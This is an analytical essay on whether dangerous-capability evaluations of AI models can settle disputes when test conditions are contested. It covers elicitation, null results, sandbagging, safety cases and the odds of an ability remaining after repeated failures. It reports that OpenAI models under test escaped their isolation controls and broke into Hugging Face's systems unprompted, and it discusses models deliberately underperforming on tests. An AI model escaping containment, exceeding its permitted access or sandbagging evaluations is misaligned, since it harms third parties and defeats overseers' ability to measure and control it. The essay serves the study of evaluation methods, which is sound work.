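# Can capability evaluations settle disputes about dangerous AI abilities when the test conditions are contested?

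## What these evaluations are and how their results come to be disputed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes and independent testing organisations also run them, generally with access granted by the developer. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that tie their safety measures to the results.

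The results are harder to interpret than those of a crash test, where the car hits the wall at an agreed speed. A model's score depends heavily on how the testers instruct it, what software they connect it to and how long they let it run. Two competent teams can test the same model for the same ability and get different results, and anyone who doubts a result can usually find a test condition to object to.

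### From a harm to a verdict

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, divides an evaluation into four steps: specify a measure of risk, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities, and extrapolate. For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let a small criminal gang with no skilled hacker break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom.

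The developer first names the harm and decides how to measure it. The measure can be a yes or no, such as whether a gang could get into a hospital's systems at all, or a quantity, such as the number of hospitals the gang could lock in a month. This choice already involves assumptions, including how much money and patience the gang has and how well a hospital defends itself.

Nobody can responsibly test a model on a working hospital's network, so the developer next builds a proxy task, a safer or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. Here it might be a simulated network of five machines, with planted security flaws and a file of random characters on the fifth machine. The model passes if it reports what the file contains. The simulation is easier than a real hospital in some ways, because a way in certainly exists and no security staff are watching, but harder in others, because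 there are no employees to trick into giving up a password.

The next step is elicitation, which is everything the testers do to bring out the model's best performance on the proxy task. They write instructions, connect the model to a command line, and let it try again when it fails.

Finally, the developer extrapolates from the simulated network to the hospital. If the model fetched the file in 6 of 20 attempts, no general formula converts that result into a number of hospitals at risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities, partly addresses this problem by setting "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that count as a sign of a dangerous level of ability. Slower "deep dives", such as attack exercises by human experts, are used to check what the automated scores mean. An internal group of company leaders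 then weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do, so the last step is a judgement even where a developer has fixed the thresholds beforehand.

### What testers can vary

Most of the arguments start at the elicitation step, because testers have so many choices there and each one moves the score.

- Prompts: a model that receives advice to plan ahead and split the job into parts often gets further than one that receives only a bare order.
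- Tools and scaffold: the scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps, and without one the model can describe an attack on the five machines but cannot carry it out.
- Number of attempts: if a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% chance per try becomes about 64% over 20 tries.
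- Token budget: tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a run that hits its limit on the fourth machine counts as a failure even if the model was about to reach the fifth.
- Refusals: a model that declines to attack the network scores zero whatever its skill, which is why testers prefer a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.
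- Fine-tuning: further training on similar tasks can bring out an ability that no prompt reaches, though it can also teach the model something it could not do before.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The institute also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. A tester may therefore use every technique on the list and still use them badly.

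The usual view is that testers should try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the people they are worried about would. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford, so the right amount of elicitation depends on which of them the developer has in mind. Redwood Research treats the testers as stand-ins for the attacker and asks whether they are at least as capable. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the likely pool of lone terrorists, but it does not outmatch everyone who might tinker with a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better-resourced or more skilled user could draw out.

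Specialists describe the resulting number differently. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Redwood's bound applies to a model in fixed conditions, and Redwood recommends repeating the evaluation as those conditions change. But by OpenAI's reasoning, a developer that tests once and then sells access for a year has published only a lower bound on what the model can do.

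### Null results, positive results and their sceptics

A test result is positive if the model shows the dangerous ability under the test's conditions, and null if it doesn't. On the simulated network, the result is positive if the model correctly reports the file's contents, and null if it makes twenty attempts without getting the file. Calling a result positive or null doesn't settle whether the gang could lock the hospital's records.

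Sceptics of a null result think the model may have an ability that the test missed. The strongest version of their objection is that testers had a few days and one scaffold, while attackers will have months and will copy whatever works, so finding nothing in a short search is weak evidence that the ability is absent. There is evidence that testers' time and access are limited. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers reported getting days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Developers' own tests have also fallen short. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though the company thought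 the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

Sceptics of a positive result think the model succeeded because of help, leaked answers or artificial conditions, or that its success does not amount to danger. They can argue that the testers planted the flaws, supplied the tools, removed the refusals and left out the defenders, and so showed only that the model can finish a job that experts laid out for it. The concern about leaked answers has a basis in practice. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He estimated that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments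 also bid. At those prices, testers have good reason to use published flaws instead, but descriptions of those may be in a model's training data.

Much of what a tester does to make a failure more convincing also makes a success easier to dispute. If the developer removes refusals, allows 500 attempts and fine-tunes the model on similar networks, a failure on the five machines becomes stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a success starts to look like a product of the setup. Without those steps, a success is more convincing but a failure is easier to dismiss. Some changes would make either result more informative, such as simulating a hospital with working alarms and unpublished flaws, but that test would cost far more to build.

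### What depends on the answer

Developers act on these results through capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

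OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about elicitation. Evaluations should approximate what the attacker in question could get the model to do, so OpenAI tests at the highest settings, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds. Testing should also reflect the access attackers will have, so OpenAI should fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights.

OpenAI applied this wording in August 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations of a forthcoming model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing part of the training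 of its latest models for two weeks because of the Astra evidence and a separate security incident. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, "with the right tools and access". Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

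In August, OpenAI acted without a positive result because it could not establish a convincing null one, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe. The September verdict has elicitation conditions written into it, and a sceptic can fairly ask which tools and whose access those conditions cover. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group and acknowledged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. A mistaken positive result would block that work unnecessarily, while a mistaken null result would give the gang access to the same functions.

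Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. Its rules on elicitation have also loosened. Early versions contained specifics such as devoting 1% of compute to elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts that adversaries would make, and the main text of the July 2026 policy has no elicitation rule.

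There are decent reasons for this, since a fixed procedure goes out of date quickly, but it changes what people can dispute. An outsider can check whether a company used 1% of its compute, but the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

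Governments rely on the same kind of evidence. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, observes that regulations and company commitments both base important release decisions on risk assessments, and that model evaluations often define the thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Yet officials and outside testers mostly see what developers choose to show them. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, told Axios that testers also depend on voluntary access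 and have to stay on good terms with the companies.

### The question, and a neighbouring one

When can a test result change how likely someone thinks it is that a model has an ability, if they reject the conditions of the test? The result does not have to win them over completely. The hard cases are those where the objection to the conditions is reasonable. Better testing will not help with someone who would dismiss any result, because they have stopped treating the matter as one of evidence. But if someone objects that twenty attempts were too few, a tester could run more, and two thousand might persuade them.

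Capability evaluations do not measure whether a model is inclined to do harm. Redwood Research distinguishes skills from propensities, but admits that the distinction is hard to make precise. An evaluation of the hospital case tests what the model can do when someone directs it to attack and removes its reluctance, not whether it would attack a hospital unprompted. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The break-in is therefore evidence about the models' inclinations as well as their abilities.

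A model's inclination can affect a capability test through sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms or its developer arranges for it to do so. A null result would then reflect unwillingness rather than inability. OpenAI lists two responses: finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored had it tried.

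## What it means to say that a model can do something

On a test that involves attacking a simulated hospital network, a model that refuses scores zero, and so does a model that lacks the knowledge to carry out the attack. Most people would say that only the second model lacks the ability. Explaining this difference requires a definition of ability, and some arguments about test conditions are arguments about which definition to use.

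### Succeeding if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed the claim that a person can do something as the claim that they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. On their account, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that language models have intentions.

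To say that a model can do something, one must first decide what counts as the model. A language model's core is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens for this function, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to choose the next token. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin treat only the core function as the model. They count everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to spot a forged vase. They do so because testers change these things from one evaluation to the next and still take themselves to be testing the same model. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. They also think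 that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model.

An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X is the best explanation for it. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also have output 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not adding.

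On the hospital network, a tester could change the random characters in the file and move a planted flaw to another machine. A model that was reciting a published solution would still attack the original machine. This test suits short answers better than long attacks, because no two attacks run the same way even when nothing relevant has changed, so testers would have to compare the outcomes of the attacks rather than the model's outputs.

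Under the full definition, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which its attempts at X reliably succeed. To apply it, testers try several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and score the rest. They therefore exclude refusals instead of counting them as failures. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries, and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. They see a difficulty with a hypothetical model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair they consider is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of taking it.

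Because the definition refers to "some set of background conditions", a tester can establish an ability by finding one setup that works, but can establish its absence only by ruling out every possible setup. Sceptics of null results can therefore always name an untried prompt or scaffold, and under this definition their objection is relevant.

### Failing despite being able to

The conditional analysis relies on a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who has it may still perform badly out of panic. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Large Language Models* that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a capacity is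 present.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers studying language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. When a model passes a test, someone suggests that it memorised the answers, but when it fails, people tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to see human qualities in software, but think it has produced the opposite bias. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

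- **Task demands.** The test requires some further skill that is not the one under study. For example, researchers who ask a model which of two sentences is better English often get worse results than researchers who check which sentence the model finds more probable. The question demands an explicit judgement about grammar, which a model can be bad at even if it tracks grammar well.
- **Computing limits during the test.** Some models do better on hard mathematics and science questions when testers let them produce more reasoning before answering. The same model can go from failure to success on the same problem with no further training.
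- **Interference inside the model.** Small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) can form a general method for solving it while still relying partly on memorised answers. The memorised answers hold the score down until further training clears them out.

A hospital test could have any of these problems. For example, if the scaffold requires commands in an unusual format, a model might find every flaw and still fail because it formats the commands incorrectly.

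Millière and Rathkopf write about debates over whether language models really reason or understand grammar. The bias they describe seems weaker among people who test for dangerous abilities, and may even be reversed. OpenAI holds that elicitation gives only a lower bound on ability, so testers who follow this position will routinely discount failures. They should be equally willing to ask whether a success came from memory or from a shortcut in the test.

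### What a score assumes

Suppose everyone agrees that the model made honest attempts and fetched the file in 6 of 20 runs. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reporting an ability of 30% is still an inference, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is.

The usual theory, often unstated, is that an observed score equals a true score plus random error, so testers can average the results to cancel out the errors. Item response theory, an alternative from educational testing, estimates a hidden ability from which questions the model got right, with more credit for hard ones. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Other theories divide ability into separate skills and may assume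 that a question requires all of them at once.

These theories can lead to different conclusions about the same hospital runs. If all 14 failed attempts stopped at the fourth machine, the average success rate would still be 30%. Under a skills theory, we might conclude that the model has most of what the attack requires and usually lacks one thing. That conclusion is much more alarming than the average if a gang can supply what is missing.

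Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Two theories of the skills behind the tasks also gave different estimates of the models' social reasoning. One included world knowledge as a separate skill, which could account for the poor scores on film recommendations, so its estimate of social reasoning was markedly higher.

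They also checked the assumption that errors cancel out, by giving the models 20 rephrasings of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rephrasings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference depended on the model and the task. On questions about causation, two smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lower with the rephrasings. The deviations were generally smaller for GPT-4.1, though not negligible. These were harmless multiple-choice questions and mostly weak models, so the effect may differ in size when the task is a cyberattack. But a test with one hand-written prompt has a source of error that more runs of the same prompt won't remove.

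Jo and Wilson propose that testers fill in an Evaluation Card with four entries: what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the testers averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories. The third entry is probably the most useful for dangerous abilities. Jo and Wilson note that their own experiment held the inference strategy constant and did not allow best-of-several sampling or extended reasoning, and a determined attacker would vary these conditions.

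One objection is that the meaning of a benchmark score hardly matters if the score predicts real-world outcomes. This is fair when there are outcomes to check the predictions against, but predictions about attacks that nobody has yet carried out have to rest on some theory of what the score measures.

### Once in 10,000 attempts

Harding and Sharadin say a model can do something only if it does it reliably, so fetching a file once in 10,000 attempts would not count. To show why, they imagine a model that picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it would produce any text, including a working attack, but it would be silly to say it can hack.

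The hospital success is not luck of that kind. If the file holds 16 random letters and digits, a guesser would get them right about once in 8 × 10²⁴ tries, so the model must have broken in. Its success is real but very unreliable. Harding and Sharadin let the reliability threshold vary with the capability, and remark that for some harmful capabilities people may worry if the model succeeds in even one situation.

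A rare success matters more when failed attempts have few consequences. At one success per 10,000 independent attempts, an attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one. Failures on a simulated network only use computing time, but in a real hospital the first few hundred might set off an alarm. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to obtain a file but much harder when the model has written 10,000 recipes for a pathogen and only one works. The success rate is also uncertain, since one success in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000.

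Even on easy tasks, there is a gap between what a model can do at its best and what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when they needed only one success in four tries. When they had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and consistent scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

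Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, and tested single answers without tools, so these figures do not predict the gap for a cyberattack. They do show that a single percentage can obscure the difference between what a model can do at its best and what it does consistently. A hospital that wants a model to read scans needs the consistent score. An attacker who can easily retry and check the results needs only the best case, while one who gets a single chance before the defenders react needs consistency, much as the hospital does.

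### Success only after fine-tuning

A model may never fetch a file on a test network until testers fine-tune it on similar networks, after which it usually succeeds. It is then unclear whether the fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

Harding and Sharadin's strict answer is that fine-tuning produces a different model with its own abilities. But they accept that if the fine-tuning needs very little computing power compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The type of training does not settle whether an ability is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that imitating good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, while training by reward may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

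Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model's score before training does not settle whether it has an ability, because it can score zero whether the ability is hidden or missing. They argue that the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability with little data and computing power, while teaching a new one takes more information.

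They propose to measure that information in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer, which is a measure of how much the answer surprises it. The tester then subtracts the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a fresh example, and adds up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*-th answer before training on it, *L* is the finished model's average loss, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If one reaches 0.5 within 20 examples, its EDL is at most about 50 bits, which suggests that the ability was nearly in place before training. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 1,250 bits, which suggests that training taught it the ability.

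This is a promising way to make the question precise, though the formula has no cut-off between drawing out an ability and teaching one. Donoway and colleagues support it with proofs and toy models rather than tests of dangerous abilities. They also warn that a model may improve early on merely because it is learning the format of the answers.

The data needed for the training may matter more to the hospital than what the training is called. A gang that has the weights can do the training if fifty public write-ups of old attacks are enough, but not if it takes thousands of worked attacks that only a government possesses.

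### Success only with a hint

Now suppose the model succeeds only when a tester tells it to look at the login page of the fourth machine. Sceptics of positive results are right to worry about this, because enough hints would give away the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts in which the model merely repeats information the user supplied, because it is then not attempting the task. But after a hint about the login page, the model still has to do most of the work.

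If the hint picks out one of 64 places to look, a user without an expert could instead run the model 64 times, pointing it to a different place each time. The hint is then worth at most 64 attempts, provided that failures have little consequence and the user can recognise success. But if the hint describes a technique that the model never produces by itself, no number of retries can replace it, and the ability belongs to the model and the expert together.

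Van Duijn and colleagues make the related point that an ability missing from a bare model may appear in the larger system once someone adds a software scaffold. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. If a scaffold can be part of the system that has the ability, there is no obvious reason why a person can't be part of it too.

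### In whose hands, and at what budget

In all three cases, the useful answer depends on who is using the model and what resources they have. This suggests saying that a model has an ability for a given kind of user and budget if such a user could do the task with it reliably enough within that budget. The kind of user covers access, skill with models, knowledge of the field and ability to check the results. The budget covers money, time and computing power. The reliability required depends on the harm. A ransom gang, for example, may need only one success a month.

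The relative definition keeps Harding and Sharadin's conditional but narrows "some set of background conditions" to conditions that the user could bring about. They take a step in this direction with their idea of deployment-specific abilities. When a company offers a model through a web page, the user controls only the prompts, so only the prompts should vary in the test. They also note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone, but leave such claims to another paper. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's split between a model's identity and its operating context. It lists access, settings, tools and computing budget under the context, and the relative definition adds the user to that list.

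Suppose each attempt on the network costs $2 and failures have no other cost. Two kinds of user then get different answers.

| The model succeeds | Gang with chat access and $1,000 | Skilled team with the weights and $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 attempts | About a 5% chance of any success | Almost certain to succeed |
| Only after fine-tuning | No, unless the developer sells fine-tuning | Yes, if the team has suitable examples |
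| Only with an expert's hint | Only if retries can replace the hint | Yes, if someone on the team knows the technique |

A professional hacker could break into the hospital with the help of almost any chatbot, and it would be odd to credit the chatbot. The definition should therefore also require that the user gain something from the model that they could not get as easily elsewhere, which is called uplift. The definition still fits awkwardly where no user directs the attack, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One can treat the developer's own setup as the user and budget, but then the word "user" means little. Researchers who want to explain why one model outperforms another also need a notion of what the model itself can do. Harding and Sharadin warn against confusing claims about models with claims about their users, and the relative definition is meant only for claims about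 users.

The main benefit of stating a claim with a user and a budget is that it shows whether two people really disagree. Suppose one says that the model can break into the network and the other says that it can't, because it needed a scaffold and 500 attempts. If both accept that a team with those resources would succeed and that someone with $20 and a chat window would fail, they were only disagreeing about the word "can". The same is true of a dispute over whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or drew out one it already had, if both sides agree on what the training requires and who could do it. OpenAI's verdict on Astra doesn't specify a user or a budget, so people could easily argue about it without disagreeing on any fact.

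Other disputes remain after the restatement. People can disagree about whether the model recalled a published solution, whether 2,000 attempts would have succeeded where 20 failed, whether a real gang would manage to build the scaffold, or whether the simulated network resembles a hospital's. More evidence would help answer all of these questions. Which users and budgets a developer should worry about is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

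The most serious objection to the relative definition is that future users may have methods that nobody can list today. A gang next year might, for example, use a better scaffold that a hobbyist has published. A developer could describe users by their money and skill and leave their methods open, but the claim would then cover methods developed later, which no test run today can check.

Putting a date on the claim solves part of the problem. A developer that sells access through its own servers can say what a gang could do with the model using this year's methods, and withdraw the model if a later test changes the answer. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, the developer can't withdraw them, so the relevant users include everyone who will ever hold a copy. The relative definition then becomes almost as demanding as Harding and Sharadin's original, under which no finite set of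 failures proves that an ability is absent.

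## How much a null result can show

Developers can act without proof that an ability is absent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model could break into the simulated hospital network, and the model then fails 100 times. If those failures justify lowering the figure to 1%, the developer may reasonably go ahead with the release. If they justify lowering it only to 41%, the test has added little. Which figure is justified depends on assumptions that the failures do not establish.

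### From failure to inability

A developer who says that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing is making an inability argument. Such arguments usually belong to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one out for cyberattacks, claim by claim. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. Reduced to its core, it has four premises:

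1. The proxy stands for the danger: a model that could attack the hospital would also have the skills that the simulated network tests.
2. Elicitation was adequate: the testers drew out at least as much as the attackers they have in mind could.
3. A capable model, adequately elicited, would have succeeded at least once in the attempts it had.
4. The model failed every time.

Most of the objections come from assumptions that developers leave unstated. *Declare and Justify*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a safety case should state and defend these assumptions. Its companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), points out that even testing an existing model requires strong assumptions about which threats matter, how well the proxy tasks represent them and how well the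 testers elicit the model's abilities.

The main objection to the first premise is that the proxy may be too narrow, because a real attacker might get into the hospital by a route the simulation leaves out. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer under pressure to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. They propose calibrating the pass mark by having people of known skill attempt the same tasks. They also limit the testing to conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. They leave novel attacks to monitoring after release, so a sceptic who worries about those attacks can accept every test result and still be worried.

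The second premise is the most disputed. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance, and a new scaffold can turn near-total failure into frequent success. They also worry that a model that partly succeeds at each part of a task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. For instance, a gang could paste in a manual for the software on the fourth machine. *Safety Cases* (2024), a general guide to such arguments, requires that the model fail even after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks, that fine-tuning reliably bring out the relevant abilities, and that the testers be about as good as users at finding dangerous strategies. Goemans and colleagues note that a state's hackers may have a private collection of software flaws to train on, which no tester can match. They propose setting the danger threshold low enough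 that a model could improve somewhat after the test and still not be truly dangerous.

The third premise can fail just because the testers stopped early. A model that succeeds on average once in fifty attempts will fail twenty in a row about two-thirds of the time. The fourth can fail because a grading script missed a success, or because a fault in the simulation made the task impossible for any model. Independent reviewers can check the transcripts for both problems, so the fourth premise is usually the easiest to defend.

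A model's failure on tests can be weak evidence that it lacks an ability in real use. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and the model did poorly on tests of these. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the failures moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's own bias, so their judgments are those of deliberate critics. But running the same tests again would not reduce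 their doubts, which were about whether the tasks measured the right thing, whether the results would carry over to real use, and whether the model had been holding back.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that probabilities would be more realistic. Restating the second and third premises as probabilities takes only a little algebra.

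Suppose the model does have the ability. Let *e* be the probability that elicitation was adequate, and *p* the chance of success on each attempt if it was. The testers make *n* independent attempts. With probability 1 − *e* the elicitation was inadequate, and the simplest assumption is that every attempt then fails. With probability *e* it was adequate, and all the attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Adding the two gives the chance that a capable model produces a null result:

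P(null | capable) = (1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *p*)^*n*

If we also assume that an incapable model always fails, the expression equals the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the null result if the model is capable divided by its probability if it isn't. This assumption is nearly exact for the hospital network, because an incapable model is very unlikely to guess the string of random characters it must report. The ratio is below 1 here, so the null result counts against the ability. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is capable by this ratio gives the updated odds.

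If a capable and adequately elicited model succeeds on 5% of attempts (*p* = 0.05), it would fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Suppose the prior probability that the model has the ability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the probability of adequate elicitation, *e*, is 0.9, the likelihood ratio after 100 failures is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006 ≈ 0.105, and the probability that the model has the ability falls to 0.105/1.105, about 9.5%. If *e* is 0.3, the ratio is about 0.70 and the probability falls only to 41%.

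| Failed attempts | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.9 | *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 30% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 41.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 9.1% | 41.2% |

The last two rows are nearly the same unless *e* is 1. More attempts shrink only the second term of the formula, so the likelihood ratio never falls below 1 − *e*. More runs therefore cannot settle a dispute about *e*. Two people who put it at 0.9 and 0.3 will be about as far apart after a thousand failures as after a hundred.

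Repeated runs can settle a dispute about *p*, the chance that a capable model succeeds on any one attempt under a suitable setup. If someone thinks *p* is only one in a thousand, and *e*, the chance that the setup is suitable, is 0.9, then a hundred failures lower the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 48%. A thousand failures lower it to 30%, and ten thousand to 9%. More runs can answer the objection that testing stopped too soon, but not the objection that it used the wrong scaffold.

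The sharp floor depends on the assumption that poor elicitation makes success impossible. This roughly holds if the model refuses every request or the scaffold garbles its commands. But a mediocre prompt might only cut the success rate from 5% to 0.1%. A thousand failures would then lower the estimate of the person at *e* = 0.3 to about 20%, and ten thousand would bring it close to zero. So before paying for more runs, it is worth asking a sceptic whether the supposed defect blocks success or only makes it rarer.

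The value of *e* also depends on whose abilities the testers are trying to match. The same 100 failures might justify *e* = 0.9 for a gang with a chat window and *e* = 0.3 for a government hacking unit. A developer could honestly report a 9.5% chance that the gang can use the model to break in, and a 41% chance that the government unit can. If it reports only "0 out of 100", readers have to estimate *e* themselves. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

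Doubt about the proxy has the same effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model able to attack a real hospital would have the skills the simulation tests, and *e* is also 0.9. If the two doubts are independent, there is an 81% chance that both premises hold, so the floor rises from 10% to 19%. A hundred failures then leave about a 16% chance that the model is dangerous to hospitals.

### Harms that are rare even when nothing is wrong with the test

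A null result can be weak evidence even with perfect elicitation if the harmful outcome is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies this limit for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. The hypotheses in that paper are about how often a model produces harm rather than whether it can.

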